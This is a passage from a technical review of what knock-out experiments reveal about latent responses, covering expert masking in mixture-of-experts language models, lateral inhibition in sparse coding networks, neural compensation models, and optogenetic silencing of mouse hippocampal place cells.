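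Yoon and colleagues tested how well untried combinations of experts work. They had Qwen3-30B-A3B, which runs eight of 128 experts, solve difficult maths problems. For each token of a correct solution, they added random noise to the scores of the 32 highest-ranked experts and selected eight, repeating this 32 times. They ran each combination in the final layer and recorded the probability of the token that came next in the solution. The table groups tokens by their average probability under the 32 alternatives.

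| Average probability under the alternatives | Above 90% | 50–90% | 50% or less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tokens | 78.7% | 14.3% | 6.9% |
| Probability with the router's own choice | 99.6% | 77.9% | 40.2% |
| Probability with the best combination | 99.8% | 88.9% | 60.6% |
| Router's own choice is the best of the 33 | 51.9% | 1.5% | 0.8% |

The alternatives' average stayed close to the router's own choice across the whole range, which suggests that unfamiliar combinations are not harmful in themselves. The results for the best combination are less informative, because the highest of 33 varying values will usually exceed any particular one. On the hardest tokens, the router's choice ranked first less often than the 3% expected by chance, but it was in the top ten 36.7% of the time, slightly more than the expected 30%. Yoon and colleagues found a similar pattern in three other models.

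They also retrained only the final layer's router to prefer the better combinations, leaving the experts' weights unchanged. This slightly raised the share of competition maths problems that two models solved within a given number of attempts. Some losing experts could therefore already handle these tokens.

This is evidence against unfamiliarity as a general explanation, but the noise often leaves the top-ranked expert in place, whereas Dai and colleagues always removed it first. *Beyond Geometric Complementarity* (Tian, Xu and Li, 2026) compared replacing only the top-ranked expert with replacing all the other winners together. Replacing the top-ranked expert raised the loss more in seven of nine layers across three models. A mask that starts at the top therefore usually removes the expert that is hardest to replace.

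### A zeroed run for comparison

A small rise in loss is also ambiguous, because the substitutes may perform the winners' function or the layer's output may hardly matter for that token. Zeroing the winners separates these cases because no substitutes replace them. Engmann and colleagues zeroed the highest-weighted winners in OLMoE, which runs eight experts per layer, using 500 tokens for each combination of layer and number of experts removed.

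| Winners zeroed | Layer 0 | Layer 7 | Layer 9 | Layer 15 (last) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.009 | 0.009 | 0.029 | 0.082 |
| 4 | 0.019 | 0.022 | 0.073 | 0.290 |
| 7 | 0.028 | 0.020 | 0.083 | 0.431 |

*Average rise in loss, in nats*

In the early and middle layers, zeroing seven of the eight winners hardly changed the loss. If masking them in such a layer also left the loss nearly unchanged, this wouldn't show that the substitutes duplicate the winners' knowledge. In the last layer, zeroing seven winners raised the loss by a median of less than 0.02 nats, but by at least 2.6 nats for 5% of tokens.

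An experimenter could therefore compare a masked run with a zeroed one, as in the block of four units. The substitutes help if the masked run has the lower loss, and they are worse than no output at all if it has the higher loss. Dai and colleagues reported only masked runs, so their curves don't show whether GShard's substitutes helped or whether GShard depended less on its top experts. Engmann and colleagues changed one layer and one token at a time, so their small numbers don't predict the effect of removing experts throughout a model, where errors can accumulate and later layers may compensate.

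### Masking the same experts for every token

Several studies from 2026 mask a fixed set of experts and rerun the router on whole texts. Salomone, Gandhi and Asaria (2026), in *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?*, tested Cohere's Command A+, which runs eight of 128 experts plus one shared expert. They used routing records to pick 16 experts for each of six subjects, three of them languages, and wrote down their predictions before masking any. They counted a set as a module if masking it did more damage to its own subject than masking 16 random experts did, and did at most a third as much damage to any other subject.

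Masking the Arabic set raised the loss on Arabic text by 1.80 nats. The limit from random sets was 0.64, and the largest effect on another language was 0.43, on English. Of the six sets, only the Arabic one met both conditions once the researchers allowed for sampling error. Masking the Spanish set raised the loss on Spanish by 1.29 nats, but also on Arabic by 0.43.

The random sets only partly control for the disruption that any substitution causes, because they match the number of masked experts but not the number of winners removed. A random 16 of the 128 experts contains one of a token's eight winners on average, while experts picked for their use on Arabic probably win more often on Arabic text. Masking the Arabic experts would then force more substitutions per token, which may explain some of the gap between 1.80 and 0.64. *RoMod* (2026) uses a similar control in a model that detects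 unusual events in video. Masking the experts that the router prefers for such events harmed detection more than masking the same number of other experts.

Particular abilities can also get worse without the loss rising. *When Load-Balancing Goes Too Far* (2026) removed eight of 32 experts from a gpt-oss model in which heavy balancing had made the experts' scores nearly equal. The model then predicted text better, because the smaller pool made it easier for the strongest experts to win, but it did worse on specific tasks. The loss can also rise without a change in task performance. When Salomone and colleagues masked the 16 experts for code, the loss on the text of programming problems rose by 1.29 nats, but the share of 60 problems solved did not change.

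Removing several experts can also do more damage than their separate effects suggest. Tseng and colleagues scored how strongly each pair of experts contributed to the same tokens and used these scores to choose which experts to delete permanently. In one model, the average pair score was a third of the average score for a single expert. When they deleted 40–50% of the experts, their method had an average rank of 1.58 among five methods, better than the methods that scored each expert separately. But the pair scores cover only the deleted experts. The method accounts for the experts that replace them by using a worst-case limit on the size of the replacements' outputs, so its success doesn't show how the replacements respond.

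### What the substitutes respond to

Losses and test scores measure the whole model. Two other studies examine the substitutes more directly, though neither measures selectivity.

*HDA-MoE* (2026) replaced one winning expert at a time with a lower-ranked expert in four models and compared the layer's output before and after. When the replaced expert was not the top-ranked one, the average cosine similarity between the two outputs was 0.949, where 1 means they point in the same direction. The study concludes that lower-ranked experts are highly substitutable and the top-ranked expert is harder to replace.

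However, much of this similarity could come from the router weights. Suppose the outputs of A, B and C have equal length and are at right angles, so that no two are similar. *HDA-MoE* gives each substitute its original router weight, so replacing B with C changes the combination from $0.5 f_A + 0.2 f_B$ to $0.5 f_A + 0.15 f_C$. The similarity is still 0.89, because A has the largest weight in both combinations. Replacing A with C instead gives a similarity of 0.30. A high similarity therefore doesn't show that the substitute responds as the winner did, and the greater sensitivity to replacing the top-ranked expert could come from its weight alone.

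Tian and colleagues came closer to measuring familiarity. For each expert, they found the 128 directions that best describe the inputs it usually receives. They then calculated how much of a new token's activity these directions explain beyond what the higher-ranked winners' directions cover. They compared each winner below the top rank with the strongest losing expert, in 39 combinations of layer and rank across three models.

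The winner explained more in all 39. In DeepSeekMoE 16B, a larger model from Dai and colleagues' paper, the winner's average lead was 2.6% of the activity that the higher-ranked winners had left unexplained. By this measure, an expert that narrowly loses a token fits it only slightly worse than the winner does. The comparison leaves out the top-ranked winner and the experts far down the ranking, which take over when an experimenter masks a large share of the experts.

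Experts familiar with the same inputs may not produce interchangeable outputs, because each expert transforms its input in its own way. The winners' usual inputs overlapped heavily, but adding the next-ranked winner still lowered the loss in 24 of the 39 combinations. The other 15 results were inconclusive.

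## Networks whose units inhibit one another

In some networks, each active unit subtracts from the input of the units whose features overlap with its own, which neuroscientists call lateral inhibition. The weakened units then subtract less from others, and the adjustment continues until the activity settles. Unlike routers and $k$-winners layers, which rank their units and let the strongest through, these networks have no ranking. Removing a winner ends its subtraction, so the value that decides a loser's output changes, whereas in a winner-take-all block it stays the same.

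### The locally competitive algorithm

Rozell and colleagues introduced the locally competitive algorithm, a well-known network of this kind, in 2008. Like a sparse autoencoder, it rebuilds an input $x$ from the directions $d_i$ of a few active units, but has no trained encoder. *Convolutional Sparse Coding via the Locally Competitive Algorithm on Loihi 2* (2026) still uses the algorithm, partly as a test workload for a computer chip modelled on neurons.

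*Sparse Codes for Speech Predict Spectrotemporal Receptive Fields in the Inferior Colliculus* (2012), which models neurons in the brain's hearing pathway, sets out the equations. Each unit has an internal state $u_i$ and an output $a_i$. In a version that allows only positive outputs, they follow

$$\tau \frac{du_i}{dt} = b_i - u_i - \sum_{j \ne i} (d_i \cdot d_j)\, a_j, \qquad a_i = \max(u_i - \lambda,\, 0)$$

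The drive $b_i = d_i \cdot x$ measures how well the input matches the unit's direction. It is the unit's pre-activation, because the other units don't affect it. The sum is the inhibition, which grows with a rival's output and with the overlap between the two units' directions. The constant $\tau$ sets how fast the state changes, and the unit outputs nothing until its state exceeds the penalty $\lambda$.

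Once the activity has settled, $du_i/dt$ is zero and the state is

$$u_i = d_i \cdot \Bigl(x - \sum_{j \ne i} a_j d_j\Bigr)$$

Each unit therefore responds to the part of the input that the other active units leave unexplained. Matching pursuit works on the same principle, but it never revises its choice of winners, whereas here all the units adjust together. The settled outputs minimise

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\Bigl\lVert x - \sum_i a_i d_i \Bigr\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i a_i$$

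which balances the accuracy of the reconstruction against the total activity. Balavoine, Romberg and Rozell (2011), in *Convergence and Rate Analysis of Neural Networks for Sparse Approximation*, analysed how the activity settles and showed that the algorithm has good convergence properties.

### Two overlapping features

Suppose a network has two units whose directions have length 1 and an overlap $d_1 \cdot d_2$ of 0.6, and the penalty $\lambda$ is 0.3. If the input is feature 1 alone, the drives are 1 and 0.6. Unit 1 settles at 1 − 0.3 = 0.7. It subtracts 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42 from unit 2's drive, which leaves unit 2 with a state of 0.18. This is below the penalty, so unit 2 is silent. The table also includes an input of feature 1 plus 0.1 of feature 2, and an input of 0.1 of feature 2 alone.

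| Input | Drives of units 1 and 2 | Unit 1's output | Unit 2's state | Unit 2's output | Unit 2's output, unit 1 removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | 1, 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.18 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Feature 1 and 0.1 of feature 2 | 1.06, 0.7 | 0.76 | 0.244 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 0.1 of feature 2 | 0.06, 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |

With unit 1 removed, unit 2 outputs 0.3 for the first input, which contains none of unit 2's own feature, feature 2. This output comes from feature 1, which unit 1 accounted for in the intact network. An experimenter who recorded only the output of 0.4 for the second input, or compared it with the output for a blank input, would attribute all of it to feature 2. Only 0.1, the difference between the outputs for the first two inputs, is due to feature 2.

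The inputs in such a comparison have to match in everything except feature 2. Suppose two more inputs each contain 1.5 of feature 1, and one of them also contains 0.1 of feature 2. With unit 1 removed, unit 2 outputs 0.6 for the input without feature 2 and 0.7 for the input with it. The outputs within each matched pair still differ by 0.1. But if the experimenter pools all four inputs, the AUC is only 0.75, because one input with feature 2 produces a lower output (0.4) than one without it (0.6).

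In the intact network, unit 2's state separates these four inputs by whether they contain feature 2. It is 0.18 on both inputs without feature 2 and 0.244 on both inputs with it, because unit 1's inhibition rises in step with the amount of feature 1 and cancels that feature's contribution to unit 2. The remaining 0.18 is 0.6 times the penalty, which keeps unit 1's output 0.3 below the full amount. Knocking out unit 1 removes this inhibition, so a researcher who can read the states can learn more about unit 2's selectivity from the intact network than from the knock-out.

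When units inhibit one another, removing a winner also changes the outputs of units that were already active, which does not happen in a $k$-winners layer. In the intact network, with feature 1 present, unit 2 becomes active when feature 2 exceeds about 0.19. When feature 2 is 0.5, unit 2 outputs 0.31, and removing unit 1 raises that output to 0.8.

A third unit can hide the latent response. Suppose unit 3's direction has an overlap of 0.8 with the directions of both unit 1 and unit 2. On the input with feature 1 alone, unit 3 has a state of 0.24 and is silent. When the experimenter removes unit 1, unit 3 becomes active with an output of 0.5 and holds unit 2's state at 0.2, so unit 2 stays silent. The same happens on the input with 0.1 of feature 2 added, so unit 2's removal depth is 2 on both inputs.

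If the experimenter removes every rival, unit 2's output is $\max(b_2 - \lambda, 0)$, the same as a ReLU with a bias of −0.3. The fully revealed response is therefore that of an ordinary unit without lateral inhibition. *Analysis and applications of the locally competitive algorithm* (2019), a Berkeley thesis, attributes the network's greater selectivity, compared with more traditional networks, to its lateral connections and repeated updating. This is a reason to expect a unit to be less selective once its rivals are removed.

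### Explaining away

Statisticians call it explaining away when evidence for one cause of an observation makes another cause less likely. *Inference and Learning in Sparse Autoencoders as Natural Gradient Flow* (Vafaii, Rao and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a wet lawn. Rain or a sprinkler could have wet the lawn, but only rain could have wet the roof. A wet roof makes rain likely, and rain accounts for the wet lawn, so the sprinkler becomes less likely.

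In their numerical version, rain and the sprinkler each have a probability of 10% before anyone looks at the lawn or roof. A network has one unit for each cause, and each unit outputs the probability that its cause is present. The lawn is equally wet in both rows of the table. Vafaii and colleagues did not remove the rain unit, but setting that unit's output to zero in their equations gives the last column.

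| Roof | Rain unit | Sprinkler unit | Sprinkler unit, rain unit removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halfway between dry and wet | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.41 |
| Wet | 0.97 | 0.02 | 0.41 |

With the rain unit removed, the sprinkler unit outputs 0.41 whether or not the roof is wet. That probability would be correct if it never rained, but when rain is possible and the roof is wet, the exact probability is 0.03. The sprinkler unit has a latent response to a wet lawn, but a wet lawn is evidence for both causes, and the state of the roof affects the sprinkler unit only through inhibition from the rain unit.

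Vafaii and colleagues also proved that if two features overlap without being parallel, no unit that simply transforms a single weighted sum of the input can always output the exact probability that its feature is present. The proof applies to ReLU and JumpReLU autoencoders, but not to TopK autoencoders, because they rank their units.

### Training an autoencoder without inhibition

To use explaining away in practice, Vafaii and colleagues built a sparse autoencoder called BeFOND, which replaces the encoder with repeated rounds of interaction between units. To test the role of inhibition, they trained 4,096 units on synthetic data generated from 16,384 known features. In the hardest setting, each data point consisted of only 256 numbers, so the features overlapped heavily. They measured how closely the learned directions matched the true ones, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

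The score was 0.28 without lateral interactions and 0.69 with suppressive ones. Vafaii and colleagues also tried a version in which units could only excite each other, as units with opposed directions do under the same equations. Nearly all 4,096 units became active, and the score was again 0.28. Inhibition helped more when the features overlapped more. The versions used the same learning rate and other main settings, but the researchers ran each from only one random start.

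These networks learned without inhibition, so the result shows that the units' directions depended on inhibition during training, but it doesn't show what happens when inhibition is switched off in a trained network. In a network trained with inhibition, a unit's drive didn't have to identify its feature alone, because inhibition from its rivals accounted for the part they shared. Disabling all the inhibition to reveal every latent response at once would therefore probably make many units respond to each other's features.

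Vafaii and colleagues also cite the reverse experiment, in which Barin-Pacela and colleagues kept a trained autoencoder's dictionary and replaced its encoder with repeated inference. This did not close the gap in feature recovery, which also suggests that much of the benefit of inhibition comes from its effect on learning.

### Compensation for a lost neuron

Unit 2's response to feature 1 misleads an experimenter who wants to know what unit 2 detects, but it improves the reconstruction. When the input is feature 1 alone and unit 1 is gone, unit 2's output of 0.3 reduces the squared error from 1 to 0.73. *Optimal compensation for neuron loss* (Barrett, Denève and Machens, 2016) proposes that brain circuits compensate for dead or silenced neurons in this way.

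In their model, a group of neurons represents a signal $x$, and other brain areas read it out as a weighted sum of the firing rates, $\hat{x} = \sum_i D_i r_i$. The best firing rates minimise the loss

$$E = (x - \hat{x})^2 + \beta\, C(r)$$

The first term is the error in the readout. The second is the cost of firing, and $\beta$ sets its weight. In most of their smaller examples, $C(r)$ is the sum of the squared rates, which favours sharing the work among neurons. To model a knock-out, they clamp the silenced neurons to zero and minimise the same loss over the rest:

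$$\min_{r}\; E \quad \text{with } r_j = 0 \text{ for silenced neurons and } r_i \ge 0 \text{ for the others}$$

In the simplest case, two neurons represent a signal $x$ as the sum of their firing rates. Minimizing the loss function, in which $\beta$ sets the penalty on firing, gives each neuron a rate of $x/(2+\beta)$. After one is knocked out, the survivor fires at $x/(1+\beta)$. For a signal of 300 and $\beta$ close to zero, the survivor doubles its rate from 150 to 300 Hz. A larger penalty makes the compensation slightly less complete, so with $\beta = 0.1$ the rate rises from 143 to 273 Hz. Barrett and colleagues studied this case, in which the circuit itself makes the correction. The areas that read the signal could instead correct for the missing neuron by doubling the weight they give to the survivor.

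They also showed how a network of spiking neurons could do this. Each neuron's voltage follows the remaining error, $D_i \cdot (x - \hat{x})$, and the neuron fires when a spike would reduce the loss. The spike lowers the error and, through inhibition, the voltages of neurons with similar weights. The strength of this inhibition is $D_i \cdot D_k$, the same kind of overlap as in the locally competitive algorithm. With two neurons, each neuron's spike delays the other's next spike, so they fire alternately. If one dies, the other loses this inhibition and fires twice as often.

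The correction doesn't require the connections between neurons to change. In a simulated network of 80 excitatory and 20 inhibitory neurons, the readout stayed accurate after the network lost 75% of its excitatory neurons, and again after it lost 75% of its inhibitory ones. Barrett and colleagues predict that compensation is faster than the timescale of individual spikes. If they are right, an experimenter can't avoid the compensation by recording immediately after silencing a neuron.

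Neurons also fall silent in the intact model, with similar effects on the rest. When two neurons have opposite weights for a signal, raising the signal lowers one neuron's firing rate until it reaches zero. Because that rate can't go lower, the other neuron's rate then has to rise more steeply. A bend in one neuron's response curve can therefore mark the point where another neuron falls silent.

### Why the neighbours' tuning shifts

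A neuron's tuning curve plots its response against a property of the stimulus, such as the direction in which an edge moves. The neuron's preferred direction is the one that produces the largest response. Barrett and colleagues simulated 20 neurons whose preferred directions were spread around a circle, then silenced those with preferences in one range. The remaining neurons with preferences closest to that range fired more, and their tuning curves shifted towards the directions the silenced neurons had preferred. Some neurons with less similar preferences fired slightly less for those directions, so silencing some neurons can also lower the responses of others.

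The two units with an overlap of 0.6 show why the tuning changes. Feature 1 is at 0° and feature 2 is at 53°, the angle that corresponds to this overlap, while an input of length 1 rotates through different directions.

| Direction of the input | Unit 2's output, nothing removed | Unit 2's output, unit 1 removed |
|---|---|---|
| −10° | 0 | 0.15 |
| 0° (feature 1) | 0 | 0.30 |
| 20° | 0.24 | 0.54 |
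| 53° (feature 2) | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 100° | 0.38 | 0.38 |

In the intact network, unit 1 inhibits unit 2 on only one side of unit 2's preferred direction. Unit 2 is active from 9° to 126°, a range centred on 67°. Removing unit 1 extends this range down to −19° and moves its centre to 53°, closer to unit 1's preferred direction. The peak stays at 53° because unit 1 is already silent there. In a larger network, other neurons may inhibit a neuron on both sides of its peak, and removing those on one side can move the peak as well.

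Silencing a group of neurons leaves a readout error in their preferred direction. The remaining neurons whose weights overlap most with that error receive the strongest extra drive, but only for stimuli that the silenced neurons used to represent. Their tuning then becomes more like that of the silenced neurons, although their own weights have not changed.

The neurons that compensate are harder to find when the stimuli are more complex. Barrett and colleagues built a model of the primary visual cortex with 288 neurons that represent image patches of 12 by 12 pixels. They silenced half of the neurons that preferred one direction, 11 in all. Preferred directions shifted across the whole population, not only among the nearest neighbours. With so many dimensions, no two neurons had very similar weights, so several others had to change slightly to replace each lost neuron.

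Some of the neurons that the model recruits for this may have contributed nothing before the loss, because the penalty on their firing outweighed the small improvement they would have brought. Once the efficient neuron is gone, the improvement they bring outweighs the penalty. An experimenter looking for latent responses could easily misread such a neuron, because it was silent, becomes active when the efficient neuron is removed, and then responds to the stimuli that the efficient neuron used to represent.

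### The recovery boundary

Compensation fails once the remaining neurons can't produce the signal with any combination of positive rates. Barrett and colleagues call this limit the recovery boundary. In a network of 32 neurons that represented two signals, the readout still worked after 25% of the neurons were lost. At 50%, all the neurons that could represent negative values of one signal were gone, so the readout failed whenever that signal was negative. The other signal was largely unaffected.

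The researchers had chosen which neurons to remove based on the neurons' preferences. When they removed neurons at random, the network tolerated the loss of 70–80% of them, but the remaining neurons then had to fire very fast. If identical neurons share a signal and 75% of them are removed, each remaining neuron has to fire four times as fast. With rates capped at 80 Hz, the network tolerated the loss of only 40–50%.

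A network can also reach the boundary when it loses its first neuron. Barrett and colleagues simulated four neurons whose weights point right, up, left and down. If the "right" neuron dies and the signal points right, the error also points right. The weights of the "up" and "down" neurons are perpendicular to the error, so firing them cannot reduce it, and the "left" neuron could reduce it only by firing at a negative rate. The three neurons therefore don't change their responses, and the error remains. In such a network, silencing one neuron reveals no latent responses in the others, although each is selective for its own direction.

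### Comparisons with recorded neurons

Barrett and colleagues compared the model with published recordings from three systems, including the goldfish brain circuit that holds the eyes in position. Neurons in the circuit's right half fire more as the eyes turn further right, and those in the left half do the opposite. After researchers inactivated the left half with drugs, the circuit could still represent positions to the right but not to the left. The model behaves the same way when it loses all the neurons with one kind of tuning, so this result fits the recovery boundary. It provides little evidence about whether the surviving neurons changed their tuning.

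The cercal system, which crickets and cockroaches use to sense wind, resembles the network of four neurons. Each neuron responds most strongly to a different wind direction. When researchers killed one of these neurons in cockroaches, the others' firing rates didn't change significantly, as the model predicts for a system without redundancy. Neurons that didn't interact would give the same result, so this is weak evidence for compensation.

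The recordings from the visual cortex of cats are the most informative, because researchers measured neurons' tuning before and while they silenced nearby neurons. They used GABA, a chemical that inhibits neurons, to silence sites that preferred a particular direction of motion. Neurons that preferred other directions fired more for the silenced site's preferred direction, and their tuning broadened. Neurons that preferred the opposite direction also fired more for the site's preferred direction. Among neurons with preferences similar to the site's, some responded more to that direction and others responded less.

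The model with 288 neurons reproduced the increases but not the decreases. When Barrett and colleagues enlarged it to 500 neurons, several neurons responded less to the silenced direction, although the average response still rose. They didn't know what share of the neurons the GABA had silenced in the cats, but the model matched the recordings across a plausible range, from 50% to 75% of the neurons with the relevant preference.

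The researchers who proposed the compensation theory write that "a strict test of our theory is left for future work". None of the experiments was designed to test compensation, and the researchers who ran them had explained each result in another way. Connections between neurons in the visual cortex could also have changed while the drugs took effect, because the drugs act slowly. The theory makes the falsifiable prediction that, after a loss, the remaining neurons should on average fire more for the stimuli that used to activate the missing ones. But a neuron with its own hidden selectivity for those stimuli would also fire more once its inhibition was gone, so the increases in the cat recordings don't show which neurons had such selectivity and which were only compensating.

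## Silencing active place cells in the mouse hippocampus

The hippocampus is a brain region that supports memory and navigation. Some of its neurons, called place cells, fire mainly when the animal is at particular locations, known as their place fields. Each environment activates a different subset of place cells, while many neighboring neurons stay quiet. In 2016, researchers at the University of Oxford published an experiment in which they silenced the neurons that had been active while mice explored an enclosure. Some quieter neurons then fired more at particular locations. After the researchers repeated the silencing over six days, the neurons also fired differently when the silencing was off.

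### Why a brain makes the knock-out necessary

In *Increased excitatory synapse size in hippocampal place cells compared to silent cells*, Heredi, Olah and colleagues (2025) imaged neurons in CA1, the hippocampus's output region, while mice ran along a virtual corridor. In each session, about half of the neurons showed no detectable activity, but about 54% of these silent neurons were active in the next session.

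An electrode outside a neuron records only its spikes, the electrical pulses it sends to other neurons. A neuron spikes when excitation exceeds inhibition by enough to push its voltage over a threshold. If it doesn't spike at some location, it may receive no excitation there, or inhibition may cancel the excitation. An electrode inside the neuron can measure voltages below the threshold. Schoenenberger, O'Neill and Csicsvari (2016), in *Activity-dependent plasticity of hippocampal place maps*, cite such recordings, which showed that a place cell's voltage can also rise outside its place field. But this voltage already combines excitation and inhibition, so it isn't a pre-activation either. An experimenter has to silence a neuron's rivals to find out what it would do without them.

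### Tagging the active neurons and silencing them

The Oxford group used mice in which neural activity could switch on an added gene. The gene, delivered by a virus, produces ArchT, a protein that stops a neuron from firing while light shines on it. Activity could not switch the gene on while the mice ate food containing the drug doxycycline. The researchers withheld the drug for three days, let the mice explore a circular enclosure for 45 minutes and then restored the drug. About 6.3% of the neurons in the CA1 cell layer then carried ArchT, compared with 0.09% in mice that had received the drug throughout. Nearly all were pyramidal cells, the excitatory neurons that include the place cells. Neurons that were active while the mice were outside the enclosure during the three days may also have produced ArchT.

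Five tagged mice returned to the circle on each of the next six days. The researchers shone light on CA1 for 30 seconds at a time, with 70 seconds off in between, up to 30 times a day. They recorded 1,083 pyramidal cells and sorted them by whether their firing with the light on differed by more than two standard deviations from their firing with it off.

| Response to light | Neurons | Mean rate, light off | Mean rate, light on |
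|---|---|---|---|
| Silenced | 133 | 1.08 Hz | 0.06 Hz |
| Increased | 332 | 0.84 Hz | 1.97 Hz |
| Unchanged | 618 | 0.70 Hz | 0.78 Hz |

The researchers called the neurons that increased their firing "alternative" neurons. These neurons' rate of 0.84 Hz is an average over all six days. On the first two days, they fired less with the light off than either of the other groups did.

Together, the silenced neurons produced about 136 fewer spikes per second, while the other recorded neurons produced about 425 more, so total recorded activity rose by about a third. If the other neurons were only taking over the silenced neurons' work, they would not need to fire this much more unless they did that work less efficiently.

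The silenced share of the recorded neurons was also about twice the share seen to carry ArchT under the microscope. Electrodes may pick up active neurons more often, and active neurons were more likely to have the tag. Or some of the 133 may have fallen silent because they lost excitation from tagged neurons. The researchers therefore call the group "putative" tagged neurons.

Two mice that had stayed on the drug throughout received the same light. None of their 358 recorded neurons showed this switch, which rules out the light alone as the cause.

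During the first days, the silenced neurons had clear place fields with the light off and the alternative neurons did not. Under light, the silenced neurons' fields broke up and the alternative neurons began to fire in a spatially structured way. The researchers measured this structure by dividing the enclosure into squares about 2 cm wide. If $r$ is the correlation between the firing rate in each square and the average rate in its eight neighbours, the spatial coherence is

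$$C = \tfrac{1}{2} \ln \frac{1 + r}{1 - r}$$

A neuron that fires at random locations has a coherence near 0, and one with a compact place field has a high coherence. The middle half of the neurons had coherences between 0.49 and 0.74, which correspond to correlations between 0.45 and 0.63.

The researchers also recorded 189 interneurons, which are mostly inhibitory. Individual interneurons changed their firing under light, but their average rate did not change. So the alternative neurons' increased firing doesn't seem to come from a general drop in interneuron firing.

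### A stored map or a new one

The alternative neurons may already have had a map of the circle, which the active neurons suppressed. The silencing would then have revealed the alternative neurons' latent responses. Or these neurons may have formed the map only during the light pulses.

The mice also explored a square enclosure every day, without the silencing light. There, the alternative neurons fired as much as the other groups from the start, so they worked normally but were quiet in the circle. This fits the idea that inhibition suppressed them in the circle. Their firing in the square doesn't show that they had place fields for the circle, because place cells can have unrelated fields in different environments.

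The neurons also had time to form new fields. *Local feedback inhibition tightly controls rapid formation of hippocampal place fields* notes that CA1 pyramidal cells can form them within a single trial. The mice moved at about 5 cm per second, so in one 30-second pulse a mouse could cover 1.5 metres, more than three times the width of the circle. The maps combine all the pulses from a session, about 15 minutes of light, so a field that formed during the first pulse would look much the same as one that already existed.

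The mice's behaviour is evidence against the simplest version of the stored-map reading. On the first days, they moved around more when the light was on, as mice do in a new place, and this difference faded over the following days. The Oxford group suggest that the alternative neurons' activity made the circle seem new. A stored map of a familiar enclosure should not have made it seem new, although an existing but unused map might have.

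The mice's reaction also matters for the model in *Three types of remapping with linear decoders* (Martín-Sánchez, Machens and Podlaski, 2025), which minimises nearly the same quantity as the locally competitive algorithm. Two place cells in the model can have the same tuning and inhibit each other, and either can fire alone without changing the position that other areas read from the network. If the alternative neurons had been such perfect substitutes, the mice should not have noticed the switch.

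*Network-centered homeostasis through inhibition maintains hippocampal spatial map and cortical circuit function* (Kaleb, Pedrosa and Clopath, 2021) simulates the experiment. In the model, the CA1 neurons in each group prefer the same location but receive excitation of different strengths. All the CA1 neurons excite inhibitory neurons, which inhibit them in return. At first, every CA1 neuron fires. Over 100 simulated laps of a track, the neurons' inputs strengthen and inhibition increases until the neurons that receive weaker excitation fall silent.

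When Kaleb and colleagues silenced the active neurons in their model, the silent ones began to fire almost immediately, but at a lower rate than the neurons they replaced. Over the next one to two seconds, the inhibitory neurons weakened the inhibition they exerted because they were receiving less input, and the new neurons' rates rose to the original level. Kaleb and colleagues report that the recordings from the mice show a similar fast rise followed by a slower one. If the model is right, only the fast rise is a latent response of the intact network. The slower rise also depends on changes in inhibition that the silencing caused, and it accounts for most of a 30-second average.

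We can't tell from the model whether the real neurons had stored place fields, because the researchers gave its silent neurons location-specific inputs from the start. Heredi and colleagues looked for physical differences between real place cells and silent ones. Across 23 neurons, the density of inhibitory synapses around the cell body was unrelated to activity. But place cells had larger spines, the small bumps on a neuron that receive most of its excitatory input. Larger spines indicate stronger synapses.

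One would expect this if all the neurons received similar inhibition and those with the strongest excitation won. It is also compatible with the silent neurons having little location-specific input. The larger spines might even result from firing, since activity can strengthen synapses.

### How repeated silencing changed the network

Repeatedly masking the same winner in an artificial network doesn't change its weights if training is off, but a brain keeps learning during the experiment. With the light off, the alternative neurons' firing rose by an average of 0.15 Hz per day, or about 0.75 Hz from the first day to the sixth, while the tagged neurons' firing fell. Spatial coherence with the light off also rose by 0.08 per day for the alternative neurons and fell by 0.07 for the tagged ones. The researchers recorded a new sample of neurons each day, so these figures are comparisons between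 groups, not measurements of change in individual neurons.

The shift didn't occur in the square, or among neurons that the light left unchanged. The researchers also tested three tagged mice that explored the circle without light and received light only afterwards, in the square, to identify the two groups of neurons. These mice showed no shift in the circle, so returning to the enclosure alone didn't cause it.

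The neurons' joint activity changed too. With the light off, the researchers looked for groups of neurons that tended to fire within the same 25 milliseconds. Tagged neurons contributed most to these groups during the first three days, and alternative neurons did during the next three.

By day six, the alternative neurons had a map of the circle that no longer depended on the light, so a recording from that day can't show how they would have responded before the experiment. In Kaleb and colleagues' model, the original map returns after a single silencing, but repeated silencing makes the alternative map permanent because the inputs to the newly active neurons strengthen. The model thus combines the two readings, since the experiment uncovers existing weak responses and then reinforces them.

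The Oxford group used this lasting change to alter a memory. They gave mice cocaine in one compartment and saline in another until the mice preferred the first. They then tagged the neurons active in the cocaine compartment and silenced them there for 15 minutes a day on three days. To measure preference, they used

$$\frac{t_{\text{cocaine}} - t_{\text{saline}}}{t_{\text{cocaine}} + t_{\text{saline}}}$$

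where each $t$ is the time a mouse spent in that compartment. The 13 tagged mice lost their preference for the cocaine compartment, while 16 control mice kept theirs. Another dose of cocaine did not restore the preference in the tagged mice, although it can bring back a preference that has faded through ordinary unlearning.

The effects of silencing can carry over within a single session. In *Deconstruction of a memory engram reveals distinct ensembles recruited at learning*, mice froze less when researchers used light to silence CA1 neurons that had been active during an electric shock or during freezing, and they kept freezing less in the next period without light. Silencing neurons tagged at other moments had no significant effect. A period with the light off is therefore a reliable baseline only if it comes before the first silencing.

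### Silencing place cells in part of an enclosure

No published study seems to have repeated the Oxford protocol directly. The closest comparison is an experiment in which Schoenenberger and colleagues silenced CA1 neurons in five rats whenever the animals entered one part of an enclosure. They recorded the neurons before, during and after a session with light, and measured each neuron's stability by correlating its maps from different sessions.

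In the familiar enclosure, 93 place cells were strongly suppressed in the lit zone, 128 fired more and 99 did not change. The cells that fired more did so within their existing place fields, and they still fired more than before in the next session, without light. The suppressed cells' fields changed inside the lit zone and did not return to their earlier arrangement when the light was off.

The stable fields need not conflict with the new fields in the Oxford experiment, because Schoenenberger and colleagues analysed only neurons with well-defined place fields. Their disinhibited neurons were already winners, so losing inhibition raised an output that already existed, as happens in the locally competitive algorithm when a competing unit is removed from around an active one. The analysis left out 204 neurons without clear fields, where latent responses would have been most likely to appear.

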